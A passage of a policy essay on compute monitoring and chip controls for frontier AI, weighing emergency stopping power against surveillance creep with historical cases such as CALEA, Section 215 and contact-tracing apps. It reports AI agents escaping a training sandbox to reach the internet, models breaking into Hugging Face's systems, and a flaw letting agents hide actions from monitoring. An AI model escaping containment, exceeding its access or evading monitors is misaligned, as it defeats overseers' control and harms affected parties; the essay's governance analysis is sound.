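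Hardware also raises *C*. A register is cheap because companies already keep most of the records. A tamper-proof enclosure makes cooling and repairs harder. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that even rare false alarms would disrupt a large cluster. If each of 40,000 enclosures gave one false alarm every hundred years, the cluster would have 400 a year, or more than one a day. If the design destroys the chip when it detects tampering, each false alarm would mean losing a working chip.

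### What a delay buys

*L* depends on what officials stop and on what other people do with the time. Some recent evidence comes from Anthropic, a leading AI company that has just delayed its own work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed the delay on 30 November 2026 in an essay that also called for new legal limits on AI development, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, 60 to 90 days at first.

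The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, ran these measures through its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results as medians.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late, while research continues | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait before each new model assists AI research, kept up while AI speeds up its own development | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
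| 60 to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later, respectively |

A six-week delay thus postpones the danger by about 5 to 7 per cent of that time. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, and stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. Lifland's group also favours much stronger measures, so a low estimate for a mild one suits its argument. Still, there are good reasons to expect a small effect. Anthropic's researchers can probably use the six weeks to improve the methods for the postponed run. Its competitors also keep working, and the danger arrives when the first developer reaches it.

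A general cut in computing power, by contrast, would leave every developer with less for both training and research. None could use the time to overtake the others, and experiments would slow down along with the big training runs. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a worldwide pause that would have this effect. Lifland also prefers limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research to blocking particular models. The AI Futures Project's own plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. A cut in one country could not achieve that. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

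The value of the option therefore depends on the kind of emergency. If the danger lies in one model, officials can prevent the loss by stopping the run that would produce it, even if research continues elsewhere. If the danger is that the whole field is moving too fast, a power to stop only runs above a size threshold could achieve little more than Anthropic's delay, since the affected companies could continue with smaller experiments. To delay the field by months, officials would also have to restrict research computing, which requires much wider coverage than a light register of the largest runs.

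### How quickly someone may need to stop a model

The autumn of 2026 also produced evidence on how quickly a training run can be stopped. On 20 September an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, was training in an environment that should have had no access to the public internet. It found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and employees took roughly two and a half hours from the alert to shut the run down themselves.

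OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, until 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause was useful because the company knew what was wrong and could test whether it had fixed it. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligent system would be safe, so a pause of the same length would do much less to reduce the danger from such a system.

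OpenAI now has a faster way to stop its models. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that covers all research work in which a model produces output, including output used in training and evaluation. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. The delay occurs because the computers check whether a model has permission to run but briefly store the answer, and the model can continue until that answer expires, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

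An expiring chip licence works on the same principle, but a 90-day licence lasts about 220,000 times as long as OpenAI's 35-second interval. An interval as short as OpenAI's would make every data centre under the scheme depend on the issuer's servers almost continuously. OpenAI can accept that risk for its own research, but a hospital or bank that rents the same kind of chip probably would not accept it.

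A government system would have made no difference on 20 September. In a register of large computations, the run would have looked like any other, and officials could hardly have acted within two and a half hours. OpenAI itself also wanted to stop the agent. The same is true of the more serious incident in July, when OpenAI models got around their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Such incidents show that companies can lose control of models in training, but they should not all count towards *p*, which covers only emergencies in which tightening by the state would help. In those emergencies, a company refuses to stop or does not know that it should, or several companies must stop together. Such emergencies may also develop over weeks, giving a slower system time to work.

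### When the option is worth little

Tightening works only if officials notice the danger, decide to act and have an effective means of acting. Suppose that in the base example they have a 50 per cent chance of noticing and deciding to act in time, and that if they do, they succeed 80 per cent of the time with the system and 20 per cent without it. This gives the 40 and 10 per cent used above. If the chance of noticing and deciding to act in time is only 20 per cent, the system improves the overall chance of success by 12 points instead of 30. The expected benefit then falls from 30 to 12, and *V* is zero even though the equipment works as well as before.

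Noticing an emergency is hard even for the company that runs the model. In October, according to BNN Bloomberg, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified this. An agency that knows only who is computing, where and how much would see far less than OpenAI's own staff, and would usually need a warning from the company, an employee or an intelligence service. More intrusive hardware would not fully solve this. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for weaknesses in a computer system, where the chip cannot detect whether the user means to repair or exploit them.

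Officials may also notice a problem and still hesitate, because the losses from halting a major training run are immediate and easy to see, while an official who prevents a disaster may never be able to prove it. *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone, and similar worries reportedly shortened the review period in the American order of June 2026. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training through a well-defined procedure that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature.

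American politicians have not agreed on who should decide. Stan describes a House bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to slow down or shut down, and a Senate bill that would leave that power with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked the Senate bill in September. That month, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order directing state officials to promote a kill switch for the most advanced models and test it regularly. Testing would help make sure the equipment works, and might make officials less nervous about using it, but it would not settle whether the evidence in a real case is strong enough to act on.

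Finally, the dangerous work may no longer need much computing power. Petrie and colleagues expect even FlexHEG devices to govern only the most compute-intensive part of AI development, because determined people will always find some computers outside the system. Better algorithms make this problem worse by reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. If that number falls to a third every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Officials could lower the threshold a hundredfold to keep monitoring such runs, but they would then also be monitoring start-ups and university laboratories, and *C*, *q* and *H* would probably all rise.

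## Why critics expect such systems to expand

In the formula for the system's value, *q* is the added chance that officials tighten the system, or turn it to new purposes, without an emergency. Critics think *q* is high because light monitoring puts a country on a slippery slope. Slippery slope arguments have a poor reputation because people often make them without explaining why one policy would lead to the next. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh offered explanations in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), and each can be compared with a particular step in compute monitoring.

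### A causal claim

Volokh says a slippery slope exists when one decision materially raises the probability that other people will later make a second decision, which supporters of the first oppose. If the first decision is to build a light system and the second is to expand it, this is almost the definition of *q*. A slope can exist even if the two decisions differ in principle. Lawyers can draw a clear line between recording who uses compute and reading what they compute, but later voters, judges and legislators may prefer a different line.

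Volokh also explains when a first step does not lead to further ones. Suppose 30 per cent of voters want no street cameras, 40 per cent want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 30 per cent want cameras with both. The moderates can vote with the enthusiasts to install cameras, and then with the opponents to keep them limited. People who expect light monitoring to stay light are relying on a similar majority against expansion, so critics have to explain what would cause it to break up.

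### Why a ready system is cheaper to tighten

One reason is that installing a limited system makes it cheaper to expand later. In another of Volokh's examples, 20 per cent of voters oppose all cameras, 20 per cent want limited ones and 60 per cent want full surveillance, but 30 per cent of those who like cameras of either kind think they are too expensive. A proposal for full surveillance therefore fails with 42 per cent of the vote, while one for limited cameras passes with 56 per cent. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs little, so all 60 per cent who like full surveillance vote for it, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

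Operating licences for large training runs could come about the same way. A legislature that wanted tamper-resistant licences today would have to wait years for the hardware, and somebody would have to pay for it. If the chips in use could already block computations, the legislature would need only a law and a firmware update. A legislator who had rejected licensing as too expensive might then support it.

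Volokh argues that one measure can make the next easier by giving a government information, tools, experience and legal power. A compute register provides information, and chips with protected keys provide tools. Nvidia is already gaining experience with location checks. Volokh illustrates legal power with gun registration. American police cannot legally search every home for guns, but a judge might let them search one person's home if a record shows that the person owns a gun. An entry in a compute register might similarly help justify a search of a data centre.

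A register matters less for compute than for guns, at least for the largest clusters, because a data centre that draws 100 megawatts is easy to find, whereas police can't guess which of millions of homes contain a gun. Registering only the largest clusters therefore makes a crackdown only a little easier, but also registering start-ups and universities would make it much easier.

None of these savings depends on an emergency. The hardware, staff and legal powers that let an honest official act within days let any other official act just as fast, so the same readiness raises both *s₁*, the chance that tightening works in time, and *q*. Extra readiness adds *pL* × Δ*s₁* to the system's value and subtracts *H* × Δ*q*. If the running cost stays the same, it is worth having only if

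*Δs₁ / Δq > H / (pL)*

In the base example from the last section, *pL* and *H* are both 100, so the right-hand side is 1. A design that raises *s₁* from 40 to 60 per cent is worthwhile if it raises *q* by less than 20 percentage points. If *H* were 1,000, the same design would be worthwhile only if it raised *q* by less than 2 percentage points.

The case for readiness also weakens over time, because an emergency may come once in a decade or never, while officials can find reasons to expand the system in any ordinary year. An added risk of 3.2 per cent a year accumulates to about 28 per cent over ten years, which is enough to bring *V* to zero in the base example.

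Weak enforcement can also split the moderate majority. Volokh imagines voters who would rather keep marijuana legal but who think a ban that people openly ignore is worse than a strict one. If changing the law takes 55 per cent of the vote, a strict ban fails with 50 per cent, but a lenient ban passes with 60. The voters who dislike ignored laws then support strict enforcement, which also gets 60 per cent.

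A light compute register is easy to ignore in this way, because cloud customers can fake their names and developers with their own data centres report on themselves. After the first scandal over a hidden training run, some people who had opposed the register would probably vote for machine-level checks. American chip controls have already developed like this. The government restricted exports, buyers got around the limits through smuggling and overseas rental, and officials responded with plans for location checks and the remote-access rule of November 2026. Martin quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security as saying the rule should stop people using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The export limits made the later rule more likely, which is all Volokh's definition requires, even if supporters can call this competent enforcement.

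### Attitudes, small steps and political power

A law can also change what people think is reasonable. Voters who lack time to study a subject may treat a policy's existence as evidence that experts found it sound. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest on complicated subjects about which few people hold firm views, though he presents this as a conjecture. Compute monitoring is such a subject. If a register of foreign cloud customers ran without controversy for five years, extending it to domestic customers might seem like a minor administrative change.

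How far monitoring expands would depend heavily on which justification people remembered. Officials might introduce the register because a handful of training runs could be catastrophic, but later advocates could cite it for the much broader idea that the government may know what anyone computes. Volokh finds a similar ambiguity in *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 case in which the US Supreme Court let police obtain, without a warrant, a list of the numbers a person had dialled. The Court reasoned both that the numbers reveal little about a conversation and that callers voluntarily give them to the phone company. Applied to compute, the first reason would protect the content of a customer's work, but the second could let the government obtain nearly everything a cloud company holds.

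Small steps attract little opposition, partly because journalists and voters lose interest by the sixth or seventh. Suppose an agency halves a threshold of 10^26 operations every year. After seven cuts, the threshold is below 10^24, and the cheapest run it covers costs about $4 million instead of $520 million. Yet a conscientious agency might make the same cuts. If better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, halving the threshold is too slow to keep covering systems of that ability. Outsiders could not tell from the thresholds alone whether the agency was expanding its reach or just keeping up with the danger.

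Finally, a measure can change who has political power. In Volokh's example, 52.5 per cent of a town's voters oppose a handgun ban. A costly training requirement then discourages new buyers, and gun owners fall from half the population to 40 per cent. As a result, 53 per cent of voters support the ban, although neither owners nor non-owners have changed their views. Operating licences could similarly reduce the number of small AI developers, because the fixed costs of compliance are hardest for them to afford. The remaining large companies might welcome a rule that kept rivals out.

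Monitoring also creates jobs for people who then have reasons to defend it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a new chief compliance officer and a national-security team, and urged Congress to give the remote-access rules a statutory basis. Three weeks earlier, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) had predicted that spy allegations involving Nvidia would help the chip measures proposed for the defence bill. The allegations did not concern dangerous AI models, but they probably made the industry's opposition look weaker. Volokh argues that legislators tend to side with whoever seems to be winning.

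Political power is nevertheless the mechanism that applies least well to compute. Strict compute monitoring would affect some of the richest companies in the world, which can lobby against it far more effectively than pedestrians can lobby against street cameras. These companies will oppose a power to halt their own training, but they have less reason to oppose a duty to report on their customers, so customer reporting is more likely to expand.

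### Function creep

*Function creep* usually means the gradual use of a system for purposes other than its original one. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines it more narrowly in *The concept of function creep* (2021), as a change in a data system's proper role that imperceptibly transforms the system and is therefore open to dispute. On this view, each change looks like more of the same, but the system ends up doing a different kind of thing. Koops thinks the term is useful for exposing this difference and calling for a debate about it.

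Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia now requires overseas neoclouds to use, is a recent test of whether such systems expand. Nvidia says its location check grew out of a feature for managing large fleets of chips, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. At the launch, Nvidia said the tool would help owners fix bottlenecks and find failing parts. A year later, it described the tool's purpose as verifying the identity and location of chips for audits by the American export-control bureau. An executive at a server company with a Malaysian branch told Martin that his firm would certainly use the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

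This is expansion as defined earlier, since the tool gained a new purpose without an AI emergency. It fits Koops' definition less well, because Nvidia announced the requirement in a press release. The case is good evidence that a tool's purpose can change within a year, but not that such changes go unnoticed.

According to an essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, function creep is how algorithmic systems normally work, because one of their main features is that functions can be added. If that is right, *q* must be high for any monitoring system with updatable firmware. But the claim covers trivial new uses as well as dangerous ones, so a high *q* that counts them all should be paired with a lower average *H*.

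### Whether expansion reverses

The harm also depends on how long an expansion lasts. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew during the world wars and the Depression, and shrank only part of the way back afterwards. Scholars call this the ratchet thesis. If it holds for compute monitoring, even a justified tightening would leave the system stricter than it was before the emergency.

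In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the thesis that emergency measures outlast the emergency. They say its supporters rarely explain what would stop a government from relaxing such measures after the danger passes, and they point to measures that governments did relax. They also question using the pre-crisis rules as the standard, since a crisis may show that those rules were too weak.

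The American reporting scheme of 2023 supports Posner and Vermeule. It lasted less than fifteen months before a new president cancelled it with a signature. But it had put no new hardware into data centres, and installed hardware makes repeal politically harder. In Volokh's camera example, a vote to remove the cameras would fail because some people who had opposed the expense would not want to waste money already spent. Chips with built-in controls would stay in use for years, and somebody would still hold the keys. A government could therefore repeal a licensing law in one day and still leave its successor everything needed to bring licensing back. Posner and Vermeule's reply works well for reporting rules but poorly for hardware.

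### Surveillance that waits for a worse government

Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, warned of this danger after leaking documents about American mass surveillance in 2013. He told the *Guardian* that little except policy restrained the agencies, and that a future leader could cite some new threat and change the policy, resulting in "turnkey tyranny". Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar point that year by imagining a government that put a camera in every home and for many years switched it on only with a warrant. Nobody would have abused the system, but it would be hard to dismantle and would give enormous power to any later official who panicked or acted in bad faith.

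A register of the largest training runs covers companies rather than private citizens, so it is far less intrusive than a camera in every home. Control over chips comes closer to what Snowden feared. The chips that train models also run them for the public, so a government that could withhold licences might cut a newspaper, a charity or an opposition party off from services it uses every day.

Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the FlexHEG device, reply that a state determined to build surveillance can already do so. That is a good answer for an established dictatorship, because *q* counts only the risk that the system adds, but a poor one for a democracy that elects a bad government for one term. In that case, the long lead time for new hardware, which makes it hard to respond to an emergency, also protects people from their government. Even on Petrie and Aarne's shortest estimate of 3.7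 years, a president who ordered new control hardware on the first day in office would have about four months left when it came into general use. If the hardware were already there, the same president could use it in the first week.

Some philosophers who have explored the case for standby surveillance also take this fear seriously. They imagine a discovery that would let almost anyone cause mass destruction. Governments might then have only days or hours to respond, but a reliable monitoring system takes years to build, so they could build one early and hardly use it. The philosophers accept that this could make oppression more likely even if the builders mean well. They suggest making the system unusable without the consent of several independent parties, and showing each official only the information needed for a decision. Even if some added risk of oppression remained, they think it might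 be worth accepting to protect civilisation.

That argument is strongest when warning times are short and the danger could come from anyone. Frontier AI training is different for now, because the largest runs take months and few companies can afford them. Officials have more time and far fewer places to watch, so they need much less standing power than the philosophical argument would justify.

### Kill switches and back doors

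Nvidia, which would have to build many of these controls, has publicly opposed them. Its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, rejects built-in controls that could disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia's processors also run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, and the company argues that a hardware switch would give attackers a single point from which to shut them down. It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia does accept optional software that the user controls.

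The statement was also a reply to China. On 31 July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but published no technical evidence. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief security officer repeated the company's denial within a week. Both sides had commercial reasons for what they said, since Nvidia wanted to keep its Chinese customers and Beijing wanted them to buy Chinese chips.

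The dispute suggests that buyers and their governments react to the mere possibility of tightening, though it gives no reason to think that the H20 had a back door. If foreign customers switch to other suppliers because they expect American officials to add controls later, the monitoring system covers less computing power, and *s₁* falls before officials tighten the monitoring.

Dormant controls are already common in other equipment. A reader of *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), a post on security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, pointed to Absolute, a company that says more than 600 million devices contain its security technology in their firmware. Absolute says the technology, once activated, survives attempts to disable it. A firm that activates it on its own laptops has chosen to do so, and Nvidia also distinguishes between controls that owners choose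 and controls imposed on them. But overseas neoclouds no longer have that choice with Fleet Intelligence, though Nvidia can still say that the tool only reports and cannot switch a chip off.

Security researchers have a more general objection. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson, Schneier and thirteen colleagues argued that giving governments special access to encrypted data creates flaws by making systems more complicated, and concentrates valuable keys where attackers will look for them. Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of 1993 that let the government recover users' keys. Its best-known flaw, however, helped users evade that access. Each message carried a field that officials needed to recover the key, but the receiving chip accepted any field that passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random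 fields until one passed, typically after about 65,000 attempts, and then send messages whose keys the government could not recover.

Chip licences could fail in either way. An owner who found a flaw like Blaze's could keep a forbidden training run going, which would lower *s₁*. An outsider who stole the signing key could install hostile firmware in data centres around the world. If licences expire, an outsider might not need the key, because blocking the issuer's servers for longer than the licence period would stop every chip that depended on them. Attackers are unlikely to manage that for 90 days, but could conceivably do it for a week. Short licence periods, which give officials quick control, therefore also make the system easier to sabotage.

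This objection is much weaker against location checks, which measure where a chip is but cannot switch it off. Nvidia's phrase "secret backdoor" also does not describe the proposals in Congress, which are public. But the objection still holds against licences and remote shut-off, because a thief could steal a key even if everyone knew the system existed.

### The improvised crackdown

Supporters of light monitoring can also argue that a government without it might respond to a crisis by seizing data centres, closing whole cloud services or demanding every customer's records, because it would not know which customers mattered. Volokh acknowledges the general point that blocking a modest measure can make a drastic one more likely, if the public becomes angry that nobody has acted. A system designed in calm conditions might also have better safeguards than one that frightened officials put together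 in a week.

The formula for *V* leaves out this possible benefit. Let *r* be the amount by which a light system reduces the chance of an improvised crackdown in an emergency, and *K* the harm from such a crackdown. This adds *prK* to the system's value. If *r* is 50 percentage points and *K* is 200, twice the harm from ordinary expansion, the gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10, which cancels the expected harm from expansion in the base example. If *r* is only 10 points, the gain is 2, and most of the critics' objection remains.

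The reply therefore depends on whether officials would use the light system instead of harsher measures or in addition to them. A register could plausibly make them more restrained, because they could find the one dangerous run and leave everyone else alone. A less scrupulous government could also use it to find targets, but the largest data centres are easy to find anyway. Hardware that can block any computation offers much less assurance of restraint, since officials could use it against a whole industry almost as easily as against one company. The threat of an improvised crackdown is therefore a good reason to record who is using very large amounts of compute, but a much weaker reason to install hardware that can stop them.

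## What happened to earlier monitoring systems

Volokh's mechanisms explain how a light system could expand, but not how often this happens. Six earlier monitoring systems provide some evidence. Officials expanded three of them: a wiretapping law, a power to demand business records, and a contact-tracing app. Another contact-tracing system and an encryption chip never expanded. Governments agreed to stricter rules for nuclear inspections after a serious failure.

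### Wiretaps on telephones and the internet

In the early 1990s the FBI told Congress that digital telephone networks were making wiretaps harder. Congress responded on 25 October 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police with legal authority can listen in. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, the industry, privacy groups and police all agreed that the law was meant to preserve existing surveillance powers, not enlarge them.

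The law set several limits. It excluded internet providers and barred police from dictating the design of equipment. Police also could not switch on a tap at a company's exchange unless a company employee took part.

The system began to expand before most of its equipment was in place. The industry's technical standard of December 1997 already gave police the location of the nearest mast at the start and end of a mobile call. In March 1998 the FBI asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, to require eleven more features. The FCC granted six in August 1999, including one that let police hear everyone on a suspect's conference call, even people on hold. An appeals court struck down four of the six in 2000, but the FCC reinstated them in April 2002 after finding that the law authorized them.

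The largest change began in March 2004, when the FBI, the Justice Department and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to extend CALEA to more services. The law let the FCC treat a new service as a telephone company if it had replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. In August 2005 the FCC used this clause to cover broadband providers and internet calls that connect to the ordinary telephone network. A coalition that included library associations, civil-liberties groups and Sun Microsystems challenged the rules in court, arguing that the FCC had no power to issue them because Congress had excluded the internet (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2005). The coalition lost in June 2006, and providers had to comply by 14 May 2007.

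Congress never voted on this extension, because the 1994 law contained both the exclusion and the clause that let an agency get around it. The FCC reasonably argued that people had moved their calls to the internet and police needed to keep the ability they already had. An agency could defend a lower compute threshold in the same way, as a response to better algorithms.

The need for new equipment delayed CALEA but didn't stop it. Companies were supposed to finish their changes by October 1998, but the FCC moved the deadline to June 2002. The industry expected the work to cost about $1.3 billion, and the FBI's estimates ranged from $500 million to $1 billion. The government could reimburse companies for changing equipment installed by the start of 1995, but they had to pay for newer equipment themselves. When the FCC extended the law to the internet, cost was therefore much less of an obstacle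 for the officials who wanted the extension.

### Salt Typhoon

In the autumn of 2024 Americans learned that a Chinese state hacking group called Salt Typhoon had broken into US communications companies, at least eight of them according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that police had requested under court orders.

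It is less certain how far the hackers got into the wiretap systems themselves. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists these systems among what the hackers obtained. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) says only that the hackers "may have targeted" them.

Matt Blaze, who found the flaw in the Clipper chip, told Congress in 2025 that something like Salt Typhoon was inevitable (Schneier 2025, *Arguing Against CALEA*). He argued that the legal requirements had hardly changed in thirty years, while the networks had become far easier to attack. But according to the FCC, the hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, so they might have got into the companies without CALEA. The evidence better supports the narrower criticism that CALEA put something valuable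 inside every network for intruders to find. In a compute monitoring system, the equivalent would be a register of who is training what or, much worse, the key that renews operating licences.

In testimony that Muffett quotes, Blaze also recommended that wiretap functions be off by default. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that turning software off is never like unplugging a wire, because the place where a tap would attach remains in the system. Dormant controls in a chip's firmware have the same weakness.

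The official response to the hack was much weaker than the original mandate. On 15 January 2025, five days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA also requires companies to secure their networks against unlawful interception. A new majority rescinded the ruling that November. It found that the earlier commission had stretched the law, which refers only to interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises", and had not invited public comment. In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill for voluntary security practices and an optional certificate (The Record, *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*; DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

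A broad reading of CALEA that extended police access has lasted more than twenty years, while one that extended security lasted ten months. The comparison is a little unfair because the FCC took public comments before the 2005 ruling and then won in court. Even so, companies must make their networks tappable, and under the new bill they could ignore its advice on protecting those networks.

### Telephone records and a secret interpretation

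Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001 after the September 11 attacks, let the FBI obtain business records if they were relevant to a terrorism investigation. A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had to approve each request. That court meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side. The power would expire unless Congress renewed it.

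The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, recounts that in 2006 the court accepted the government's argument that Section 215 permitted bulk collection of telephone records. The National Security Agency (NSA) then collected the call records of every customer of the largest telephone companies, according to *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance* by the non-profit Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government argued that all of them were relevant because analysts could not know in advance which ones would lead to a terrorist.

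This expansion required no new law and little new equipment, because the companies already kept the records for billing. Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, before the public knew how the court had interpreted it. Cloud companies also keep billing records, so a similarly broad order could require them to hand over data on their customers' compute usage.

Snowden's leaks revealed the programme in June 2013. That December, President Obama's review group found that it "was not essential to preventing attacks" (quoted by the Cato Institute). The oversight board concluded in January 2014 that the programme lacked a viable legal foundation and had shown only limited value. A federal appeals court agreed in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorize it. Congress let the power lapse for a day, then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection.

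The reform replaced the original system with a smaller one, in which telephone companies kept the records and the NSA could request those connected with a particular suspect. POGO describes the new system as a concession to win the intelligence agencies' support. The NSA still received about 434 million call records in 2018, including duplicates, from orders covering 11 targets, according to the intelligence agencies' transparency report. It suspended the collection in early 2019 after weighing its intelligence value against the costs and problems with compliance and data quality. Section 215's expanded powers lapsed on 15 March 2020, although they still apply to investigations that began earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*.

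Critics of compute monitoring can point out that the legal cap failed for seven years without the public knowing. Supporters can reply that Congress banned bulk collection within two years of the disclosure, and that the replacement programme has also ended. That makes it an exception to the pattern Macnish and Henschke (2023) describe in *The Ethics of Surveillance in Times of Emergency*, in which special powers introduced after September 11 have outlasted the enemy they were meant for. The programme was also poor insurance, because it gave the NSA an enormous amount of data but did little to improve the chance of preventing an attack. In the formula for the system's value, this is a small gap between *s₁* and *s₀*.

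### TraceTogether

Singapore launched its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones near each other exchanged codes by Bluetooth and stored them. If a user caught Covid-19, health officials asked for the stored codes and used them to identify the user's contacts. According to MIT Technology Review's *Singapore’s police now have access to contact tracing data* (2021), the government had said it would use the data only for contact tracing. That promise was the only limit on other uses. By 21 December 2020, more than 70 per cent of people were using the app or a small token that did the same job. MustShareNews' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data* suggests that this may have been partly because the government had said it would soon require one or the other in public places.

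On 4 January 2021 a minister told Singapore's parliament that police could obtain any data, including TraceTogether data, for criminal investigations. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used* (2021) cites the Criminal Procedure Code, which already applied when the app was launched. The government's promise had therefore been wrong from the start, and officials did not need to change the law or the technology. They rewrote the privacy policy the day the minister spoke.

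Singapore's government partly backed down on 8 January, when it admitted its error and promised a law in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2021). Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the system, told parliament that he had perhaps been so enamoured of its ingenuity that he "got blindsided" (Malay Mail, 2021). The law, which parliament debated as an urgent bill on 2 February, restricted police use of the data to seven types of serious crime. Speaking for the opposition in that debate, Lim said the government could have avoided the furore by being clear from the beginning (*COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, 2021).

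TraceTogether expanded from public health to policing, contrary to the government's promise. However, the new law let police do less than the Criminal Procedure Code had allowed. The government shut the system down in February 2023 and deleted the data, except for records from one murder case.

### Apple and Google's exposure notifications

Apple and Google built a different system for the same purpose. Phones exchanged random codes that changed every few minutes. A user who tested positive could choose to publish the codes their phone had sent. Every other phone downloaded this list, checked it against the codes it had received, and warned its owner if there was a match.

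TraceTogether also stored contacts on phones at first, so local storage alone does not explain why the two systems turned out differently. Singapore's government could link the codes to people once it had them. If police got a suspect's data, for instance by asking for the token, as Malay Mail described, they could therefore learn whom the suspect had met. With Apple and Google's system, no authority had a table linking codes to names. The Massachusetts government's page *About MassNotify* says the codes in its version contained no personal information or location data.

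At least one government tried to collect more data. In April 2021, Apple and Google blocked an update to the official app for England and Wales that would have asked infected users to upload a list of places they had visited. The companies' terms forbade apps that used their system from collecting location data. This is better evidence that the cap worked than the absence of scandals in American states, where officials may never have asked for more data.

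The system also ended as planned. Most American states still using it turned it off on 11 May 2023, according to *Successful COVID-19 Exposure Notification System Shuts Down in Most States* by the Association of Public Health Laboratories, which helped run it. 9to5Mac reported that iPhone users saw a message saying that their phones had stopped logging nearby devices and that old exposure data was automatically deleted. Virginia's government had said from the first day that it would take its app down when people no longer needed it, and it did so, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *COVIDWISE Exposure Notifications App to be Retired*. Apple and Google switched off the underlying system in September 2023, according to Wehealth's *Google & Apple have shut down Exposure Notifications*.

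Because the system protected privacy, officials could not see who had met whom or contact people who ignored a warning. Use was also patchy. Macnish and Henschke cite an early estimate that 60 per cent of people would have to use a contact-tracing app for it to succeed. Singapore reached that level, but 9to5Mac says Apple and Google's system never came close to widespread use. Even so, APHL cites research estimating that it prevented about 6,000 infections and saved 30 to 120 lives in Washington state in its first four months.

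The protection also depended on two companies. A government could not weaken it without their help, but the companies could have changed their own software and terms. Nvidia did something similar with Fleet Intelligence.

### The Clipper chip

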